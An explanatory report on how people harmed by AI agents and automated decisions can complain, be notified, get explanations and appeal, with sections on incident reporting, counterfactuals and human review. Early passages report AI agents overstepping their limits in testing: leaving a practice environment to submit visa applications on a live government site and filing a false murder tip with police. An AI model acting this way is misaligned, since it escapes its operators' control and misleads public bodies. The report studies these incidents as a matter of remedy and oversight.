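### Somewhere to complain

The organisation using the agent would normally run the contact point for complaints, since it chose the task and can usually correct the result. Shi and DiFranzo propose that each complaint go to the record of the action it concerns rather than a general feedback queue. The organisation would state in advance who reviews complaints, what evidence it keeps and what remedies it offers. People who never used the agent could complain on the same terms as its users.

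Many companies have a customer service address, and the GDPR requires organisations that collect personal data to publish contact details. Ana could write to either address, but staff may close her case when they can't find a customer number for her. A private person who uses an agent to run errands has no complaints department, so the agent's developer would probably have to provide one.

Handling requests takes staff time, particularly if one faulty agent writes to ten thousand strangers in an afternoon. Staff at the contact point also need to check who is asking, because a violent former partner could pose as Ana to find out where she works. Shi and DiFranzo suggest showing an affected person only the action that involved her, its claimed basis, the organisation responsible and the available remedy. This would protect other people named in the log, but staff would still have to confirm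 that the caller was Ana.

### Being told without having to ask

Both remedies depend on the affected person noticing something, and the Philadelphia police did not notice anything. A duty to notify would require the company running the agent to contact affected people first.

The US government announced such a duty on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional". It told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the affected organisations and the public, and help for "any harmed Americans". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force's statement did not explain how the government would enforce these demands or what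 the penalties would be. The mandate is addressed to AI companies, and it is unclear whether a debt collector that only uses an agent would count as one.

European law already imposes a narrower duty to report. An organisation that suffers a personal data breach must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The debt collector's email might count as a breach because it disclosed information about Ana to someone with no right to it, but an invented murder tip that names nobody probably would not.

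A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of a problem would have saved the Philadelphia police a few days at most. To shorten the other 72 days, Anthropic would have had to check its agents' actions much sooner, for instance by reviewing each morning every form they had submitted to a government site the day before. Such checks cost money, and outside a test they also require staff to read what customers' agents did.

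Someone also has to decide who counts as affected. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved, but a false tip also concerns the victim's family, and telling them about a tip that nobody read might distress them for no benefit. Notifying individuals can also require the company to collect more data about them. For example, the debt collector might need to find Ana's home address to send her an apology for looking her up.

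### Reports to the government

Incident reports go to public bodies, which can compare cases from many companies. In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for AI developers to report breaches and other incidents. A day later the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They ask companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. They also set up channels for sharing reports, including those of near misses.

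Hoefer explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and in doing so compromises the limits its operator had set. The definition doesn't require harm to an outsider. The visa applications appear to fit, because the model left its practice environment for a live government system. The murder tip is less clear, since Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Ana's case would almost certainly fall outside the definition, because the debt collector's agent did what its operator wanted, but to the wrong woman.

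Incident reports could reveal that agents keep submitting forms on live government sites, but they give the person affected no remedy. Companies also have a reason to avoid candid reports. Hoefer notes that such a report sets out what failed and what engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site. If that protection also kept the reports secret from the people affected, they would be worse off.

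### Undoing what the agent did

Shi and DiFranzo want organisations to plan repairs before they let an agent act, sorting its possible actions by what can be done about them afterwards. Someone can restore a shared file from a saved copy or cancel a booking within the cancellation period, but a non-refundable ticket may call for compensation. They recommend stronger checks before actions that nobody can reverse.

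Many actions can already be undone within a single system. Programmers, for example, routinely restore earlier versions of code. Undoing an action is harder once its effect has reached somebody else's system. Anthropic could not delete the tip from the police department's records, and the debt collector cannot delete the note in Ana's payroll file. At most, the debt collector can write to her employer, say that the enquiry was a mistake and ask the payroll office to remove the note. If the payroll office has already passed the information to a pension provider, the correction has to go there as well, and the debt collector may not know that the pension provider exists.

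Repair also depends on keeping records long enough for someone to discover the problem. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it could not have found the tip there in September, and perhaps nobody ever would have. But long-term logs of everything an agent reads and sends would contain a lot about its users and the strangers it encounters. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting retention periods by type of action, restricting who can open the logs and preserving specific records once a dispute begins. A company could then delete the log of a weather search within days but keep records of all its agent's messages to strangers for a year.

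Some harm cannot be repaired, and the United States has not settled who pays for it. The draft SAFE AI Act, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

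## What does a working appeal need, and how do appeals turn out?

Even if nobody disputes that Ana may challenge her refusal, she still has to learn that software played a part, find out why the lender turned her down, see the income figure it used and send in the second payslip. Then someone with the power to lend has to review the file and correct the decision. Each step depends on the one before, so her appeal can fail even if the lender handles most of the steps properly.

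### Notice

Ana's letter has an officer's signature. If the letter doesn't mention software, she has little reason to ask what a document reader recorded.

The Colorado General Assembly's act requires two notices. Before the decision, the lender must disclose that it uses the technology, and a prominent public notice or link is enough. After a refusal, it has 30 days to write to the applicant. This second notice must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explain the rights to correct data and ask for a review. It must also include instructions for getting the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

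The lender owes those further details only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". Developers must supply what deployers reasonably need to provide those details, and must notify them if they withhold something. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft of the state's rules, would also require a company that builds someone else's covered technology into its own product to obtain the documentation and pass it on. At Ana's lender, the agent's vendor would have to get the documentation from the AI laboratory. But a laboratory that never marketed its language model for such decisions may not owe any documentation, and the lender could then truthfully reply that it doesn't know.

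California's notice comes earlier and contains more. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business must give it before or when it collects the data, and must describe which kinds of information affect the output, what the human's role is and what happens to people who opt out. This helps people decide whether to accept the process, but a notice written before the decision can't explain what went wrong in it.

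Colorado may not at first punish companies for notices that are late or lack detail. Crenshaw quotes the department as saying that the attorney general will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

### Reasons a person can use

The leading EU case on giving reasons for automated decisions began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient, yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good. She went to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually held that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The ruling left open what the agency had to hand over, and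 the court she asked to enforce it referred the question to the CJEU.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on how a company must explain an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it, and neither is a detailed account of every step. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

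The word "actually" means that a general leaflet on how credit scoring works is not enough. The court also addressed secrecy, which SCHUFA had cited when it withheld its weights from OQ. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must now give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

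BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, concludes from the judgment that the purpose of an explanation determines how much it must contain. The paper quotes the American law professor Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." By that standard, a letter that gives Ana's income as the reason for her refusal but omits the figure of 2,100 euros is inadequate. She would first have to show, however, that the refusal counts as an automated decision.

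Colorado's statute requires the lender to describe the decision and the technology's role but does not expressly require reasons, which the August draft adds. Under the draft, a reference to the lender's internal standards would be too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. If a risk score was a principal reason, the lender would have to disclose the score and identify the data behind it. A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons would not comply, so a supplier's failure to provide information might excuse a missing version number but not a missing reason. A creditor that already sends the refusal notice required by federal law could add Colorado's details to it instead of sending a separate notice.

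Even so, a lender could probably satisfy the draft by writing that it refused Ana because of a risk score of 78, based on her income, credit score and loan size. She would see nothing wrong with this explanation, because she knows her income is modest and would likely conclude that it was too low.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, raised this problem with the department in October. The summary in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information". If she learned that the employer had recorded four months of relevant experience against a required twelve, she could dispute the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on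 it. For Ana, the factors are her income, score and loan size, and the reason is that managers decided to refuse the bottom fifth.

### Was the AI Act's right to an explanation postponed?

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a second EU right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, including those for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when an officer has signed off the decision, which makes it potentially wider than the one CK used.

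Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies listed uses as high-risk has been postponed to 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no system counts as high-risk, so the right does not apply. Ana could answer that legislators did not postpone Article 86 and that the list already includes credit scoring. The lender probably has the better argument on the wording, but a court would have to settle it.

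Two other rules weaken the right in practice. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case has also been postponed, so few people will know to ask. The act will apply to most systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that, so a lender that keeps its old risk model unchanged could stay outside the act for years.

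Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the explanation. BEUC reads this to mean that the GDPR right takes precedence whenever it applies. BEUC wants official guidelines that would have companies explain significant decisions without being asked. A company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to give its reasons within a short deadline. A person who found signs of a breach could then take the explanation to a market surveillance authority. The authority might investigate the lender, but it would not decide whether Ana gets her loan.

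### What a counterfactual explains

The CJEU suggested explaining what data would have had to be different for the result to change. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It is attractive because the company can provide it without publishing its model.

Suppose the lender's risk model adds one point for every 50 euros of monthly income and one for every 10 points of bureau score, and subtracts one for every 500 euros borrowed. Ana's recorded income of 2,100 euros adds 42 points, her bureau score of 600 adds 60, and the loan of 12,000 euros subtracts 24, for a total of 78. On the day she applied, the bottom fifth of applicants were those with fewer than 90 points.

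| What changes | Points for income, bureau score and loan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 + 60 − 24 | 78 |
| Income of 2,700 euros | 54 + 60 − 24 | 90 |
| Bureau score of 720 | 42 + 72 − 24 | 90 |
| Loan of 6,000 euros | 42 + 60 − 12 | 90 |
| Income of 3,400 euros, her real income | 68 + 60 − 24 | 104 |

The lender could truthfully offer Ana any of the three changes that reach 90. If it writes that an income of 2,700 euros would have been enough, she will see at once that something is wrong, because she earns 3,400. If it writes that she could have borrowed 6,000 euros, she may take the smaller loan and never find the mistake. The lender decides which change to mention, and the smaller loan is the more natural one to suggest.

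These calculations explain the score of 78 by showing what the risk model would have done with a figure other than 2,100, but they don't show where the 2,100 came from. A counterfactual for the whole chain would show that if the document reader had picked up both payslips, it would have recorded 3,400, the model would have produced 104 points and the agent would have drafted an approval. Somebody would have to rerun all three systems to establish that. The lender can rerun its own model quickly, but the document reader belongs to another company, which may have changed it since.

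Reaching 90 points doesn't guarantee a loan either. Suppose the lender's written policy also excludes anyone who has been with their main employer for less than a year, and the agent checks this after the score. An applicant who raised her income to 2,700 euros could pass the risk model and still be refused. The threshold also changes with the pool of applicants, because it marks off the bottom fifth. If next month's applicants are better off, the threshold might be 94, and the advice in Ana's letter would be out of date.

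### Seeing the data and answering it

Ana could ask for her data instead of an explanation. Under the GDPR, the lender normally has a month to send it, and a usable reply would show "monthly income: 2,100 euros" and name the document reader as the source. Without that figure, she would be arguing about the wrong thing. She might send a reference from one of her employers praising her reliability, and the reviewer would refuse her again because it didn't address the low income figure.

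Colorado's August draft would let people obtain the scores, rankings and inferences about them as well as the facts. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the lender would have to present these in a form that lets the person decide whether to seek a correction or a review, so unexplained internal codes would not be enough. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's right of access covers the parameters that generated the output, the output and how the business used it. California has a separate right to correct personal data, but the new regulations don't mention it in connection with automated decisions.

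All of this assumes that the data still exist. Colorado deployers must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a decision. The statute's examples are version identifiers and logs of changes, and it does not expressly require the lender to keep the scanned payslips. If the document-reading company deleted them after a month, Ana would need her own copies.

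Once she has found the error, she needs a way to contest it. Colorado's right of correction doesn't cover scores, so the lender could correct her income and leave her score at 78. Under the August draft, the lender also doesn't have to accept extra information from her until she requests a human review. She would be wise to request the correction and the review together.

Time also matters, particularly if the course fees are due in three weeks. Thornhill asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. An American law on credit card bills provides something like this. If a cardholder disputes a charge in writing within 60 days, the card company must answer within two billing cycles, and 90 days at most, and may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. This kind of protection suits a benefit that an agency wants to cut off, because the agency can keep paying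 during the review. It helps less with a refused loan, where the lender could at most keep the application open and hold the interest rate.

### Reconsideration

If the reviewer reruns Ana's application with the same income, the model will produce 78 again. The refusal will look sensible again to a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary.

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review addresses both problems. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to change the decision. They must consider the "relevant, available primary evidence" and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. In Ana's case, the primary evidence is her payslips and bank statements, so a reviewer following the definition would read them.

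Seyfarth reports that the August draft went further and called, where feasible, for a reviewer who was independent of the original decision-maker, not that person's subordinate, and able to carry out the review without help from the technology. The draft also listed factors for judging when a review is commercially reasonable and set a presumption in favour of review in some cases. The department revised the draft in October, so the final wording may differ.

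Independence is harder to arrange than it may seem. A lender with two loan officers, one of whom reports to the other, can meet the condition only when the senior officer reviews the junior officer's decision, which is presumably why the draft says "where feasible". Whether a trained and independent person would catch the error depends on how well people review a machine's work.

### A system built for argument

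Most review procedures are added to systems designed to produce answers. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes software whose reasoning is open to challenge. The software was built for heating and air-conditioning equipment, where a company has to label thousands of sensors correctly before it can monitor them. A wrong label can send a technician out with the wrong diagnosis.

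When a label is in dispute, several agents submit arguments for and against each candidate label. Each argument cites a source and has a base score between 0 and 1. A staff reviewer can accept, reject, edit or add arguments. The software recalculates the result after every change but commits nothing until the review ends. It keeps rejected arguments and the original wording of edited ones, so an auditor can later see what the reviewer changed and recompute the outcome without running any AI model.

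To compute an argument's strength, the software starts with the argument's base score, adds 0.3 times the strength of each supporting argument, and subtracts 0.3 times the strength of each attacking argument. It then passes the result through a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and repeats the calculation until the strengths stabilise. A candidate's total is the strength of the arguments for it minus the strength of those against it.

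The same arithmetic could apply to Ana's income. One agent argues for 2,100 euros, citing the payslip it read, with a base score of 0.8. Another argues for 3,400, citing deposits from two employers in her bank statements, but gives this argument a base score of only 0.4. The totals come to 0.69 and 0.60, so the software selects 2,100. A reviewer then adds the second payslip as an argument for 3,400. The software gives arguments added by a reviewer a base score of 0.85, and the two arguments for 3,400 now support each other. The total for 3,400 rises to 1.39, so the software selects that figure instead.

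This is a better record of an appeal than a note that somebody reviewed the file, since it shows which piece of evidence changed the result. But the method uses a logistic function, so an argument with a base score of zero and nothing for or against it still has a strength of 0.5, while a perfect one reaches only 0.73. Three worthless arguments supporting each other would total about 1.76 and easily beat a single excellent one. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that the presence of an argument can matter more than a modest change in its base score, and suggest screening out sources that don't apply to the case.

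No one has shown that the design improves decisions. In the worked example, a disputed warranty claim, review changes the diagnosis from a faulty sensor to a faulty linkage, but the designers chose the base scores themselves to illustrate the method. The reviewer is an employee, so someone adapting the system for loans would have to let Ana submit arguments, or at least require the reviewer to enter hers. They would also have to make sure that the corrected income then went back through the risk model.

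### Remedy

An appeal that gets Ana an apology but no loan has failed. The obvious remedy is to approve her application on the terms she would originally have got. If she has since borrowed from a more expensive lender, a full remedy would also cover the extra cost, but none of the review rights described here clearly requires that.

The correction also has to reach the other places the error spread to. If the agent stored its summary in Ana's customer file, the next agent to open the file may still read that she has a low income.

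CK's case shows that a successful challenge can fall well short of a remedy. She went to a regulator and two Austrian courts, and her case then went to the CJEU in Luxembourg. There she won a clearer right to an explanation of why she was refused a phone contract. The CJEU does not decide the underlying dispute, and the right to an explanation does not entitle her to the contract.

### Should people have to appeal for themselves?

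American proposals on automated decisions have mostly favoured duties on organisations, such as audits and impact assessments, over an individual right to contest the result, while European law includes both.

Legal scholars who favour an individual right argue that hearing people makes decisions more accurate, because they often hold facts that the decision-maker lacks, as Ana does. They also argue that respect requires letting someone who may lose a home or a job because of a decision answer it, even if her answer changes nothing. And an institution that has to give reasons to the people it refuses has a motive to find out what its reasons are. An audit does little to achieve any of these aims, because it treats people as cases in a sample.

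The credit card rules have worked on a very large scale since the 1970s, which counts against the usual objection that private companies make too many decisions to hear everybody. They also suggest that the details of the procedure matter a good deal, since they set deadlines, assign duties and protect the cardholder while she waits. The GDPR, by contrast, gives people the right to contest a decision but leaves the procedure almost entirely to the company that made it, which has little reason to make appeals easy.

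A more serious objection is that appeals put the work on the person who has already been wronged, and those with the most to lose are often the least able to do it. Ana has to understand the letter, request her data, spot the error, find a payslip and write a clear reply, perhaps between shifts at two jobs. Someone who struggles to read the language, is ill or fears annoying an employer may give up at the first step. If mainly confident and well-advised people appeal, a generous appeal system could widen the gap between them and everyone else, while letting the company say that anyone could have complained.

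This is a strong argument against relying on appeals alone, but a weak one against having them, since abolishing Ana's appeal would not help the people who never file one. It also matters for how appeals are designed. Under BEUC's proposal that companies explain decisions without being asked, applicants would no longer have to request an explanation. A lender could also let a debt adviser or union appeal on someone's behalf. More usefully, once Ana has shown that the reader misses second payslips, the lender could search its other refusals for applicants with two employers and reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

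### How many people appeal, and how many win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private health insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 the plans made about 50 million prior authorisation decisions and refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals. The insurers, which hear the first round of appeals themselves, fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals appealed.

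That works out at roughly 374,000 appeals and 306,000 successes, with about 2.8 million refusals that nobody appealed. The figures don't show how many of the refusals involved AI. A reversal means the patient should have had the treatment, but it doesn't always mean the insurer misjudged the file it had. The doctor may have won by sending a test result that was missing the first time.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge online platforms that remove their posts or suspend their accounts. The platform must give reasons and state whether it used automated means. The user can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform must not decide the complaint by automated means alone. After that, the user can go to a certified out-of-court settlement body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

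Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reported in 2025 that it had received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first months and decided more than 1,500. It overturned the platform's decision in over three quarters of the disputes it decided. That figure includes default decisions, in which the user won because the platform hadn't provided the content for review, so it partly measures how well platforms cooperated. It also covers decisions by both human moderators and software, and is of little use for predicting how appeals against a lender's decisions would turn out.

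### What a win rate hides

The success rate of appeals covers only the decisions that people challenged, so it can differ from the error rate across all decisions. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications, 1,000 people appeal, and reviewers overturn 800 of the refusals. If the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 80 per cent of the appealed refusals were wrong, but the number of wrong refusals among the other 9,000 is unknown.

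| Share of the 9,000 unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals in total | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 8% |
| One in ten | 1,700 | 17% |
| Four in five, as among those appealed | 8,000 | 80% |
| All | 9,800 | 98% |

The third row assumes that the people who appealed were typical, which is unlikely. Ana is more likely to appeal if she has a second payslip than if she really earns 2,100 euros, and this selection would put the true figure below 80 per cent. But others with equally good evidence do not appeal because they never learned that there was anything to dispute, and if there are many of them, the figure could still be high. We cannot tell from the win rate alone which effect is larger. Even the 800 is uncertain if reviewers also make mistakes, or if a lender grants small appeals because contesting them costs more than making the loan.

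In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used a prediction tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care under Medicare Advantage. They alleged that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, which they treated as a 90 per cent error rate, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions. If the families' figures are right, about 20 of every 10,000 denials were appealed and about 18 were reversed. The other 9,980 were not appealed, so the number of wrong denials could be anything from 18 to 9,998.

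A low success rate for appeals is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that a lender's first decisions are careful, or that its reviewers approve whatever the loan officer decided. To narrow down the explanations, someone would have to check a random sample of unappealed refusals against the applicants' payslips.

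## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Ana's loan officer could have opened her payslips before signing the refusal. If she appeals, another employee will review the same file, perhaps with the same summary on the screen. The laws that might help her rely heavily on such reviewers. Researchers have tested how well people review AI decisions, and the results are mostly discouraging, though much depends on what the reviewer looks at.

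### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

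Most of this concerns what the overseer can do, so a lender whose officers could override any recommendation, but never did, might still comply. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether requiring awareness of automation bias is enough, or whether the law should regulate the bias itself.

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review goes further by covering the reviewer's conduct, such as whether they consider the primary evidence. The state also requires developers to give deployers instructions for human review and a list of the system's known limitations.

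California's three-part test decides whether the state's rules on automated decisions apply at all. An earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency said it narrowed this to technology that replaces the human, partly to simplify compliance. A business whose reviewers meet the test is therefore exempt from the rules, even if those reviewers miss many mistakes.

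A newer California statute, SB 947, covers dismissal and discipline at work from 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

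| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Able to override or stop the system | Authority to approve, modify or override | Authority to make or change the decision | Employer must drop output that the person cannot corroborate |
| Evidence | None specified | Relevant, available primary evidence | The output and other relevant information | Data behind the output, or other supporting information |
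| Knowledge | Able to understand limits and interpret output | Training, and information about limits and main factors | Knows how to interpret and use the output | None specified |
| Deference | Able to remain aware of automation bias | Must not default to the output | Must analyse the output | Must corroborate it |

SB 947 comes closest to requiring a result, but it may let a reviewer confirm a decision using the same faulty data that produced it. Suppose one of Ana's employers is a warehouse, and its attendance software recommends dismissing her for eleven late arrivals. The clock at her entrance runs ten minutes fast. A manager opens the clock's records, counts eleven late arrivals and confirms the dismissal. The statute allows corroboration with the data "used to produce the ADS output", so the manager's check might satisfy it, even though asking Ana's supervisor would have exposed the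 error.

Ana could not sue over it under the statute either. Earlier versions of the bill let workers claim damages and covered "deactivation", which usually means closing a gig worker's account. Legislators removed both provisions, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the statute, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

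None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### Why people defer to software

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the software didn't flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) gave an early demonstration of the second mistake, using students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Both groups had the same gauge readings, but the students with the aid had stopped checking them carefully.

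Expertise helps only partly. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

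The EDPS gives several reasons why a reviewer might go along with a system, including that they may feel unqualified to question a complex calculation or fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. In Ana's case, the lender will find out if the officer approves a loan and the borrower defaults, but will probably never find out if the officer refuses someone who would have repaid. An officer concerned about their own record therefore has good reason to sign the refusal.

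Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART from 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still decided whether to charge someone or offer rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the score. The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should design safeguards as if the system operated autonomously.

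People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the machine's good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A reviewer who does this catches some of the machine's errors but adds new ones.

### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

The most relevant test for a case like Ana's comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

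The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs after seeing their age, gender, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had paid more back.

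The researchers split the professionals into three groups of similar size. One worked alone, and another received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI advice, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but were still biased by nationality. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and against Italians. They were about as likely to follow one model as the other, so their oversight did not filter out the discriminatory advice.

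The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But even this weak influence changed whom the professionals discriminated against.

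Most participants would have earned more by following the model every time than they did by choosing for themselves. The models' advantage would probably be smaller with new applicants, because the models were trained on the same 528 applicants the professionals were choosing between, and the researchers did not test them on a separate group.

The experiment also casts some doubt on Article 14's emphasis on awareness, since people who had been explicitly warned were still influenced. Some of them may have followed the advice on purpose, because they were paid for performance and thought gender predicted it. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions were right.

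The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is a reasonable reading, but the participants were choosing between strangers online for a few euros. Ana's officer also reads a fluent paragraph explaining why she should be refused, which could well be more persuasive than the table of grades the participants saw.

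### When review adds mistakes

Suppose a lender's chain makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 30 of the wrong ones and overturns 45 of the 900 that were right. The lender now has 115 wrong decisions instead of 100: the 70 the reviewer missed and the 45 new ones. The lender could still truthfully report that human review had corrected 30 decisions.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators, describes such a reviewer with two rates. This one catches 30 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of correct decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if

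share of decisions that are wrong × catch rate > share that are right × wrongful overturn rate.

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 45 per cent of errors or wrongly overturn only about 3.3 per cent of correct decisions.

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 before review | Catch rate | Wrongful overturn rate | Wrong decisions after review |
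|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 5% | 115 |
| 100 | 30% | 2% | 88 |
| 100 | 60% | 5% | 85 |
| 300 | 30% | 5% | 245 |
| 20 | 60% | 5% | 57 |

The last row shows why review gets harder to justify as systems improve. When only 20 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, even a reviewer who catches most of those errors nearly triples the total by wrongly changing some of the 980 correct decisions.

Telling the reviewer to be more sceptical tends to raise both the share of errors caught and the share of correct decisions overturned. Under the standard model, in which the reviewer's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong decisions, this reviewer could catch 44 per cent of the errors while overturning 10 per cent of the correct decisions, which would leave 146 wrong decisions in total. A more reluctant reviewer of the same ability, who overturned 1 per cent of the correct decisions,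 would catch only 11 per cent of the errors and leave 98. No degree of scepticism would bring the total much below 97.

The most direct way to help reviewers tell right decisions from wrong ones is to give them better evidence. An officer who opens the payslips can check the 2,100 euros by adding two numbers, instead of guessing from the agent's summary whether it sounds plausible. If that raised the catch rate to 90 per cent and cut wrongful overturns to 1 per cent, the 100 errors would fall to 19. Primary evidence is therefore perhaps the most valuable part of Colorado's definition.

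Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals, and refusing a good applicant does twice as much harm as lending to a bad one. Correcting 30 wrongful refusals then prevents as much harm as 60 wrongful overturns would cause, so the reviewer does more good than harm even after making 45 wrongful overturns. The lender might consider bad loans the worse error, since it loses money on them, while Ana is harmed by a wrongful refusal.

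The same arithmetic explains why appeals can work even when routine checking doesn't. If 800 of 1,000 appealed refusals are wrong, the same reviewer, who corrects 30 per cent of wrong refusals and overturns 5 per cent of right ones, fixes 240 and spoils 10. The errors fall from 800 to 570. A reviewer who hears from the applicant should do better, because the applicant can point to the mistake.

### Where people and software do better together

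Breast cancer screening in Germany provides one of the largest recent tests of people and AI working together. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) compared results for 463,094 women. Radiologists who used the AI system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3), so they didn't find the extra cancers simply by recalling more women.

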